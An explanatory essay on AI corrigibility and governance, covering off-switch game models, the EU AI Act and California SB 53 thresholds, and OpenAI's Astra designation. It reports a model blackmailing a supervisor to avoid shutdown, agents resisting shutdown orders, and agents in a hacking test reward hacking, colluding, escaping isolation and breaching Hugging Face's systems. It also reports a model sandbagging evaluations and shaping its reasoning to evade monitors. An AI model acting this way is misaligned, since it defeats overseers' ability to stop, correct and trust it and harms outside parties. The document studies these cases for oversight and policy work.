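IEEE's committee on AGI and superintelligence advised developers of potentially dangerous systems to make them "safe by design", meaning that the safety precautions should turn out to be unnecessary if everything goes according to plan. The precautions it had in mind were boxes, which confine a system to an isolated computing environment; tripwires, which respond to a specified sign of danger; monitors; and limits on the actions a system can take. The committee wrote that developers should use all appropriate precautions, but as fail-safes rather than as the first line of defence. In its example, a system that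 has strong incentives to manipulate its operators, but cannot do so because its actions are restricted, is not safe by design even if it never harms anyone.

One argument for this order is that a restraint works only against behaviour its designer anticipated. A more capable system has more ways of reaching a goal, and the designer must block every harmful one, but there are fewer to block if the goal itself is harmless.

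The committee also argued from the history of the programming language C. Its developers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character, instead of recording the text's length at the start, because this was more economical and elegant. That choice made programs vulnerable to buffer overflows, which were still among the most common and damaging security flaws decades later. The committee feared that AI developers might likewise settle on a method early, find that it produced systems that were hard to align, and be unable to change it.

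The ranking is hard to apply in practice because engineers can attack a box to see whether it holds, but in 2016 nobody had a test that could show that a machine's goals needed no restraint. A developer who cannot show this has to rely on the fail-safes, wherever they rank. IEEE's committee partly addressed this problem by asking research teams to build better test environments and boxing tools, and to make their systems corrigible.

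### Why an off switch is a design problem

A machine built to achieve a goal has a reason to resist shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because it will usually achieve less of that goal once somebody switches it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to cancel this incentive by adjusting the machine's goals. At best they obtained a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

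Russell and three co-authors tried a different approach, which was to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot that is considering an action worth some amount *U* to a human being. The robot's aim is to do as well as possible for the human, who knows *U*, but the robot has only a set of probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

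- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer by announcing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action, which is worth *U*, or presses the off switch, which is worth 0.

A human who judges rightly allows the action when *U* is positive and presses the switch when *U* is negative. Deferring therefore yields *U* or 0, whichever is larger. Its expected value (the average over all cases, weighted by their probabilities) is E[max(*U*, 0)]. Without the human's answer, the robot has to make one choice for all the cases together, and the best it can expect is max(E[*U*], 0). In any single case max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0, so its average cannot fall below either alternative:

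E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is worth 4 more than acting at once because the human prevents that much expected loss by pressing the switch when *U* is −10.

On these assumptions, the robot serves its own goal by leaving the switch working. This result depends on the human having a reason to press the switch. Random presses would carry no information about *U*, so deferring could never beat the better of the other two choices.

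### When people err or know less

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived the value of deferring to a human who sometimes chooses wrongly, as real overseers do. This value is the expected gain from good actions the human allows, minus the expected loss from bad actions the human allows by mistake. If the human in the example wrongly blocks good actions and wrongly allows bad ones at the same rate *e*, deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. The table shows how this value falls as errors increase, and adds a second robot that is 95% sure its action is good.

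| | Robot 60% sure | Robot 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 2 | 9 |
| Deferring, human never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Deferring, human errs 5% of the time | 5.5 | 9 |
| Deferring, human errs 10% of the time | 5 | 8.5 |
| Deferring, human errs 40% of the time | 2 | 5.5 |

The robot that is 60% sure does better by deferring if the human errs less than 40% of the time. For the robot that is 95% sure, the limit is 5%. Because the stakes here are equal on both sides, the robot has a reason to defer only if it expects the human to err less often than it would.

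Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot certain of *U* gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and loses by deferring to anyone worse. Sometimes it is right not to defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot's incentive to bypass people depends on its confidence, which may not match its accuracy. A robot that is certain but wrong has the same incentive, even though that is when people most need the switch.

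Designers could keep the robot uncertain, but in the same paper, making it more uncertain than the evidence warranted reduced the value it produced for the human. The loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to control very capable machines this way, because they are likely to have many options.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In one of their examples, a person asks a machine to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the machine knows which version its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

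| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version running | +3 | −5 |
| New version running | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, a rational person refuses on the old version and agrees on the new one, and the average result is 1. If the machine runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. Always deferring is therefore not the best policy, even though the person makes no mistakes and shares the machine's goal. Garber and colleagues also proved that a machine that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. Giving the person more information does not reliably help, since it sometimes makes the machine defer less.

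Later researchers looked for ways around these results. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a small set of values that guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, partly by penalising any opening move that permanently removes future options. The guarantee covers machines with exactly those values, and developers would still have to find a way to instil them.

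Philosophers disagree about how much such models prove. Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects a better result if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) answers with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when he asks. He also argues that the technical solutions proposed so far greatly reduce performance, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found for added uncertainty.

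### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have concentrated on the person overseeing the machine. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

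These provisions cover delegation and stopping in more detail than any of the early documents. They also make the European Parliament's kill switch a legal requirement, although Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The clause on automation bias aims to lower the overseer's error rate, which the Off-Switch Game suggests is worthwhile. But Article 14 does not require a test of whether a system would interfere with its stop button. This omission matters little for software that ranks job applications, though it would matter more for a system capable of acting against its operators.

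The duty does not yet apply. The EU originally planned to apply it to listed uses such as recruitment and border control from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed it to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The first stop buttons will therefore become compulsory almost eleven years after Parliament's resolution. Article 14 also leaves out much of the work at frontier developers, because it covers high-risk uses, while general-purpose models have separate duties, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market.

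### Tests of whether models accept shutdown

By 2025, researchers could study the question by testing working systems. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails that implied a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a larger study, which Thorstad also reviews. They gave thirteen models a series of math problems, warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming, and counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority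 over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

Thorstad accepts that the study shows some resistance in some situations, but he doubts that it supports fears of a catastrophe. The study used a single task in which nothing was at stake, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that telling three leading models how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening, eliminated the resistance. This suggests that the models had partly misunderstood what the experimenters wanted. It is less reassuring about whether people can rely on shutdown to keep control, since a person in an emergency may not have time to word the order carefully.

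In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks and let models check a digital signature to confirm that a shutdown request came from their authorised operator. They inserted the request into recorded sessions of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) and observed the response. Seven models each faced 150 tasks or sessions, with six wordings of the request at ten points, for 63,000 tests in total.

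The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Some agents carried on even after confirming the signature, and these cases were 60.8% of the failures in the developers' sessions. Agents often explained that their work was unfinished, although the reasons a model writes may not be what caused its behaviour.

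These failure rates are far below those in Schlatter and colleagues' first experiment, but the tests differ too much to show a trend. The rates still fall short of the European Parliament's standard of human control "at all times". At a failure rate of 3.6%, agents would fail to obey about 36 of every 1,000 stop orders.

In an earlier round without signatures, the failure rate on command-line tasks rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from zero to 23.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised shutdown requests in material that the agents read during their work. The correct response was to continue, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 such requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Like the lightning strike in the Off-Switch Game, a planted request carries no information about what the operator wants. A stop control therefore needs a reliable way to identify the person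 using it. The early documents that called for kill switches and controllability did not specify one.

All these experiments test whether a model stops when told to. They reveal little about alignment, since a model that stops can still have goals that people would reject. They also do not show what a model would do if stopping meant giving up much more than an unfinished programming task.

### The Hugging Face incident

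In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models, without being told to by anyone, got around the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, which OpenAI was running with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the model could do.

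OpenAI identified four patterns behind the behaviour. Agents sought high scores in ways the test's designers had not intended, known as reward hacking. They also persisted with tasks that appeared impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that another company's systems might be outside the task's scope. One of them paused for this reason, and another agent then told it to go ahead.

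METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research on a separate analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, whereas OpenAI put more weight on attempts to look up solutions. On either account, the agents pursued a better score in ways nobody at OpenAI wanted.

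CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. In IEEE's terms, the isolated environment was the first line of defence against models that were not safe by design. The incident supports the committee's ranking, but it is also a reason to build better fail-safes, because OpenAI could not have made the models safe by design in time for the test. The company later tightened its requirements for both alignment and isolation, and temporarily paused some training.

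Delegation failed too. OpenAI had handed over a test with a defined target, and the agents extended it to other companies' computers.

OpenAI did not stop the tests sooner because the people who needed to act did not know there was a problem. Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, but OpenAI began halting the tests only after a security alert on 19 July. One internal team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, yet the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs and failed to act on them. A duty to report incidents would not by itself have solved this problem, because a company can report only what it has recognised.

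The outside analysis cannot show how avoidable the delay was. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and the week before the alert, so the public account of both depends largely on OpenAI's own investigation.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

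In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October.

This case bears most directly on delegation, because the authorised scope of a task is what people have chosen to hand over. An agent that exceeds that scope makes decisions that nobody delegated to it, even if it would stop at once when told. Under Asilomar's principle 16, people choose what to delegate, but their choice has little effect if the system does not keep to it. OpenAI itself decided to hold the model back, based on its own tests. Article 14 would not have required this, since the article's duties were not yet in force and concern particular high-risk uses.

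## Rules that tighten as capability grows

The duties in Article 14 depend on what people use a system for. Several early authors wanted a developer's duties to become stricter as its machines became more capable. Such a rule needs a trigger, a measured level at which the stricter duties begin. Many building codes, for example, require sprinklers above a certain height, which a surveyor can measure in metres. Machine ability has no comparable unit, and the early authors who proposed triggers did not suggest one.

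### Altman's checkpoint

Altman made his trigger part of a five-part plan for regulating superhuman machine intelligence, which began with observation. Governments would look for groups anywhere in the world that were training a significant machine intelligence or already getting help from one. Companies working on such machines could keep their methods secret but would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Regulators would still have something to measure, because they can test what a system does without knowing how it works.

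Altman then suggested safeguards that regulators could require "beyond a certain checkpoint". Developers would work only on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to any network. A person would have to approve each round of self-improvement before the software could continue, and outsiders would review certain parts of the code. Altman doubted that these measures would stop anything except accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link. He cited the AI-in-a-box experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to let it out, using only typed messages. Some of the guards gave in. An air gap doesn't prevent this kind of persuasion, and neither does an approval step if the machine can persuade the approver.

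The third part of the plan set rules for the first superhuman machine. It had to obey Asimov's zeroth law, detect any others under development without acting against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world. A company would earn little from such a machine, so it would have little reason to build one. Altman also wanted generous research funding for groups that complied with the rules, which might have helped. The last part was a longer-term framework for living with such machines, possibly by merging with them, and he thought the details could wait.

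Altman expected the law to work largely through financing, because most venture capital firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws, and he thought a well-funded group was more likely to succeed than a "lone wolf in a garage". He cited SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that a private company developed and the US government classified, as a precedent for controlling private research. He also addressed the objection that regulation would let another country develop the technology first, replying that a little regulation was unlikely to cancel out American companies' head start.

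He also predicted that critics would find the plan not nearly specific enough, and he agreed. He did not say how capable a system would be at the checkpoint, which tests a company would show the regulator, or what result would count as crossing the threshold.

In May 2023 Altman, by then running OpenAI, returned to the subject with two of its co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposes an international authority with power to inspect and restrict any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computation. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The essay also suggests that leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Such a limit would be harder to write than a threshold, because it needs a scale on which equal gains mean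 the same at every level, whereas a threshold needs only a test that separates systems above the line from those below it. The essay gives no number for the threshold or the growth limit, but it names computation as something an inspector could track.

### Events fixed in advance

IEEE's committee on AGI and superintelligence wanted organisations to set up review boards for projects that aim to build very capable and autonomous systems. Organisations would decide in advance which events would trigger a special review, rather than tying it to a level of ability. The committee's three examples were a system dramatically outperforming expectations, improving itself rapidly or showing a failure of corrigibility.

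The committee wanted decisions made early because, it warned, cognitive biases can make researchers too optimistic about the benefits, dangers and ethical problems of their own work. A team that has just had a spectacular result is poorly placed to judge whether the result is alarming, particularly if a review would delay publication. A list written beforehand leaves less of that judgement to the team.

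IEEE also advised research teams, without setting a trigger, to be ready to put significantly more effort into safety as capabilities grow, and to build systems that fail gracefully if their abilities increase unexpectedly fast. This avoids having to choose a threshold, but a team could claim to have followed the first half of the advice after increasing its safety budget by only 1%.

The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles take a similar approach. Principle 20 calls for care and resources "commensurate" with the profound change that advanced AI could bring, and principle 21 calls for efforts against risks to match their expected impact. Principle 19, the disputed caution about upper limits on AI capability, supports both, because a planner who assumes that AI will soon stop improving will expect little impact and prepare for little.

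Principle 22 comes closest to a trigger. It requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to rapid growth in quality or quantity. The word "designed" narrows this considerably. A company may build a model to write software for its customers, and its own researchers may then use it to build the next model. The first model may speed up AI development even though nobody designed it for recursive self-improvement.

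None of these documents defined how to measure its threshold. Nobody can tell whether a system has outperformed expectations unless someone recorded them beforehand. "Rapid" self-improvement could mean a doubling of ability in a year or in an afternoon, and it is unclear whether ignoring one stop order in ten thousand is a failure of corrigibility. These gaps leave the decision to the developer, who can always maintain that the threshold is still some way off. They are understandable, because nobody had a very capable system to test in 2015 or 2016.

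### Compute thresholds in two laws

Lawmakers in the 2020s chose to measure computation. Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely. A model qualifies if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the July 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 51* keeps that threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

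The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A company that has trained or begun training a model above that threshold is a frontier developer. It becomes a *large* frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's backers raised this figure from $100 million to meet objections.

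| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million a year, for the heavier duties |
| Main duties above the line | Assess and reduce systemic risks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | All frontier developers: publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Large ones: also publish a safety framework and comply with it |
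| Who can move the line | European Commission | The legislature |

The revenue test protects small companies from costs they may be unable to bear, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A start-up with wealthy investors and no customers could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and still avoid the heavier duties. The California Legislature acknowledged part of this problem in the law's findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

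A developer can estimate its training computation with a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For a large language model of the usual dense kind, in which every part of the network works on every piece of text, computation is about:

6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

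Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters on 15 trillion (1.5 × 10^13) tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25, operations, which is nine times the EU threshold but 10% below California's. The company therefore has to assess and reduce systemic risks if it offers the model in the EU, but the model does not make it a frontier developer under California law.

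The company could still cross California's threshold later. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original training, so a little over 10^25 further operations would take the total past 10^26. The total is also an estimate, and the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. With an error that size, the true total could be anywhere between 6.3 × 10^25 and 1.17 × 10^26. This would make no difference in the EU, but it could put the model above or below California's threshold.

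The European duties can begin before the model exists. Providers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the threshold. Since they allocate computing resources in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate whether it will before the main training run starts. Providers can argue that a model is an exception, but they have to supply the evidence, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. Safeguards that remove the risk are not grounds for an exception, because the classification depends on what the model can do. Releasing a model as open source does not exempt providers from the extra duties either, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

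### Why lawmakers count computation

Computation measures the resources used to train a model and is only an indirect guide to what the model can do. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with ten times that amount to play chess would still not qualify if it could do little else. The Commission's guidelines also include real but unnamed language models. One with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on about eleven times as much text. It took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which is above the threshold but does not show that it is the more capable model.

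Better training methods cause a larger problem over time. If they halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 after three years and 6.25 × 10^24 after four. The four-year figure is below both thresholds. The halving rate is only an assumption, but any steady improvement will eventually have the same effect. Meanwhile, larger budgets will push models that are no longer among the most advanced over the threshold, so a fixed threshold can become both too lax and too strict.

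Developers can also transfer ability from a larger model to a smaller one through distillation, in which the smaller model learns from the larger one's outputs. The European Commission doesn't require a provider to count the computation that went into training the larger model. The thresholds also exclude computation used after training, even though more time to reason or better tools can improve a model's results.

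The reasons for counting computation anyway are mostly practical. A company can estimate the figure before training, when it has no model to test. The estimate combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number, and even a small company can calculate it cheaply. Outsiders have some chance of checking it too, because large training runs need a lot of hardware and leave purchase orders and electricity bills. The guidelines' second method multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. One of its examples uses Nvidia H100 chips, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50%. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 23 days to perform 10^25 operations and almost eight months to perform 10^26.

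Altman's 2015 point about financing also suggested this. If superhuman machines need a great deal of money, a government can find the developers by looking for the money or what it buys. The argument weakens as training becomes cheaper, and it never applied to stolen or copied models.

Both laws try to limit the damage from a bad proxy by allowing the threshold to change. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies. Article 51 lets the Commission change the figure and add benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve. California's legislators removed a similar power from their bill. The version that passed requires a state department to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature.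 The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this, and both considerations favour measuring computation over testing ability.

Both laws use computation mainly to decide which developers must study their models more closely. A company whose model is above the European threshold must evaluate it, and a large frontier developer in California must explain how it defines and assesses its own capability thresholds. Computation is a crude measure but easy to apply, and using it this way is sensible, much as a doctor might use age to decide whom to screen. It works as long as most dangerous models are above the computation threshold and the later tests are good.

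### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, in December 2023. The framework includes a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and build working *zero-day exploits* (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention.
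- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

This is a much clearer trigger than Altman's checkpoint, although "many" systems and "broad" goals still require judgement. It also meets IEEE's request that organisations set their triggers in advance.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level.

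The tests show how hard it is to measure ability near the top of a scale. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that information about those flaws had leaked into the training data, which would make the score meaningless as a measure of skill, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

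These results are strong evidence of unusual ability, but weaker evidence that it extends to "many" critical systems, since the expert assessments OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. Still, OpenAI had good reason to act before testing Astra more widely, because classing a model as Critical too early causes some delay and inconvenience, while doing so too late could allow serious attacks.

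### What the designation changed

In August, before the designation was final, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. The new controls included isolated testing environments, restricted network access, stronger protection against model theft and automated monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent. By the time of release, the company also required models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use them, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

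Some of that summer's restrictions had another cause. OpenAI had paused certain training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra took no part, and it held back some larger runs until 28 August while it raised its security standards. The pause was a response to an actual failure, so the threshold may not have been its only cause.

The designation also limited who could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions. When OpenAI released the model on 3 September, it kept those functions for a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. For everyone else, the company trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving the rest for other safeguards to catch. Axios'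 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI's policy thus shares features with Altman's 2015 plan. The plan covered both malicious people who misuse a machine and machines that act unpredictably on their own, as do OpenAI's safeguards for Astra. OpenAI's restricted networks are a weaker form of the plan's air gap. The plan had a person approve each round of self-improvement, but OpenAI relies heavily on automated monitors, which can stop a task and, in some products, ask the user to review it. The biggest difference is that Altman wanted a government to set the checkpoint, whereas OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided what would follow. It released the model two days after the designation because it judged its own safeguards sufficient.

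SB 53 gives such policies some legal force. A large frontier developer has to follow the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer chooses the thresholds and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore penalises a company more readily for breaking its own rule than for writing a weak one.

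Capability thresholds also have a weakness that compute thresholds lack: a model may hide what it can do. OpenAI found that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors rely on. OpenAI obtained these results mostly by instructing the model to evade its monitors, and other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break security restrictions. The results don't show that Astra hid anything in the tests behind its Critical designation, and hiding its abilities would probably have led to a lower rating. The problem concerns later models that appear to fall just below a threshold. A model cannot reduce the computation already spent on its training, so a law that uses both measures is harder to evade than one that relies on tests alone.

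### Whether IEEE's events have happened

Astra may have outperformed expectations. OpenAI's announcement on 7 August referred to significant advances in evaluations over the previous few days, which suggests some surprise. But without a published forecast, outsiders cannot tell how far the results exceeded the company's expectations. The European Commission asks providers who dispute a classification to submit actual or forecast benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses, which predict a larger model's performance from that of smaller ones. If developers had to file such forecasts for every large model, a regulator could define IEEE's event as a result outside the predicted range.

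Failures of corrigibility have occurred repeatedly, at least in tests. In the study by Biyani and colleagues, some agents ignored shutdown requests in every set of tasks. If a single failure triggered a special review, developers would be under review all the time. A usable trigger needs a failure rate, such as one in 1,000 tests, and a standard set of tests. It should probably also give more weight to failures in which the agent understood the request.

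The evidence on rapid self-improvement comes mainly from Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models for the ratings. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), its report on the model it launched that month, found no sustained twofold acceleration.

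These findings are compatible. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time and Claude completes its share instantly, while everything else takes as long as before. The remaining work would take 74% of the original time, so research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to remove half the work. If the total amount of research is fixed, as this calculation assumes, the real gain is probably smaller, because Claude's share takes some time and people have to check it. But if Claude runs experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried, its share could grow without saving any time, or progress could speed up by more than this calculation predicts.

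The two figures also measure different parts of recursive self-improvement. Claude's growing share of the work shows that AI is increasingly helping to build AI. The process becomes recursive in the worrying sense only if each improved model also speeds up work on the next. The system card's finding is closer to a test of that, and at the levels Anthropic reported, the evidence for it is weak. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is a good reason to repeat both measurements often, preferably with outsiders doing the rating.

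Neither law sets a threshold for the share of research that a model does or for how much it speeds research up. Under Article 51, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the same duties whether Claude does 1% or 90% of the research. The California Legislature's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Self-improvement matters under that definition only if it makes one of these outcomes more likely.

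California's rules on internal use do come close to the subject. A large frontier developer has to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from models it uses inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These duties resemble Altman's suggestion that companies periodically show regulators their current capabilities. But the summaries follow a set schedule, so a jump in Claude's share from 26% to 60% would not by itself require an earlier one.

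Altman proposed requiring a person to approve each round of self-improvement, but neither Article 51 nor SB 53 includes that requirement. Any stricter duty would have to come from a company's own policy. OpenAI lists AI self-improvement among the capabilities its framework addresses, alongside biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. Anthropic also has a policy, but it dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

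## Explaining decisions and reporting failures

The early documents agreed on transparency, which covers four duties. A company can tell people that a machine is in use (notice), give the reasons for a single decision (explanation), establish why a harm occurred (investigation), or tell the public what it is building and why (public disclosure). These duties involve different information and audiences, and a company can perform one well while neglecting the others.

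### One refused loan

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans, uses it to score new applicants and turns down a woman who wants to borrow €10,000.

Notice means telling a loan applicant that a model scored her application. Without that, she may not know to ask for reasons or for a person to look at her file. The European Parliament's model licence for designers includes a similar duty to ensure that people can identify a robot as a robot when they deal with one. Nadella went further in the passage that OnMSFT reproduced, calling for "not just intelligent machines but intelligible machines" and writing that people should understand how the technology sees and analyses the world. A bank could meet that standard with a good leaflet on credit models and still not tell the applicant why it had refused her.

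An explanation would give her those reasons, so she could correct an error in her records, dispute the decision or pay off a debt before applying again. The European Parliament made the broadest demand. It wanted companies to be able to give the reasons for any AI-assisted decision that substantially affects someone's life, and to reduce the system's computations to a form people can understand. Japan's transparency principle similarly asks that people be able to explain and verify how AI networks behave. Asilomar's principle 8 requires an auditable explanation only in judicial decisions, so it would not help a borrower.

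Suppose the bank refuses applicants from one district twice as often as applicants with similar incomes elsewhere. No applicant can see this from her own file. An investigator needs the stored applications, the scores and the version of the model that produced each score, and could use them to prove discrimination or make the bank retrain the model. Asilomar's principle 7, which the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) reproduces, covers this case: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." The European Parliament's black box would store much of what the investigator needs, but the Parliament proposed it for advanced robots, and the bank's model is software with no physical body.

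Public disclosure would reveal what the bank built the model to do. A bank that uses a model to predict who will repay can refuse different people than if the model predicted who will pay the most in interest and fees. If the bank had to publish that goal, legislators or journalists could object before anyone was refused a loan.

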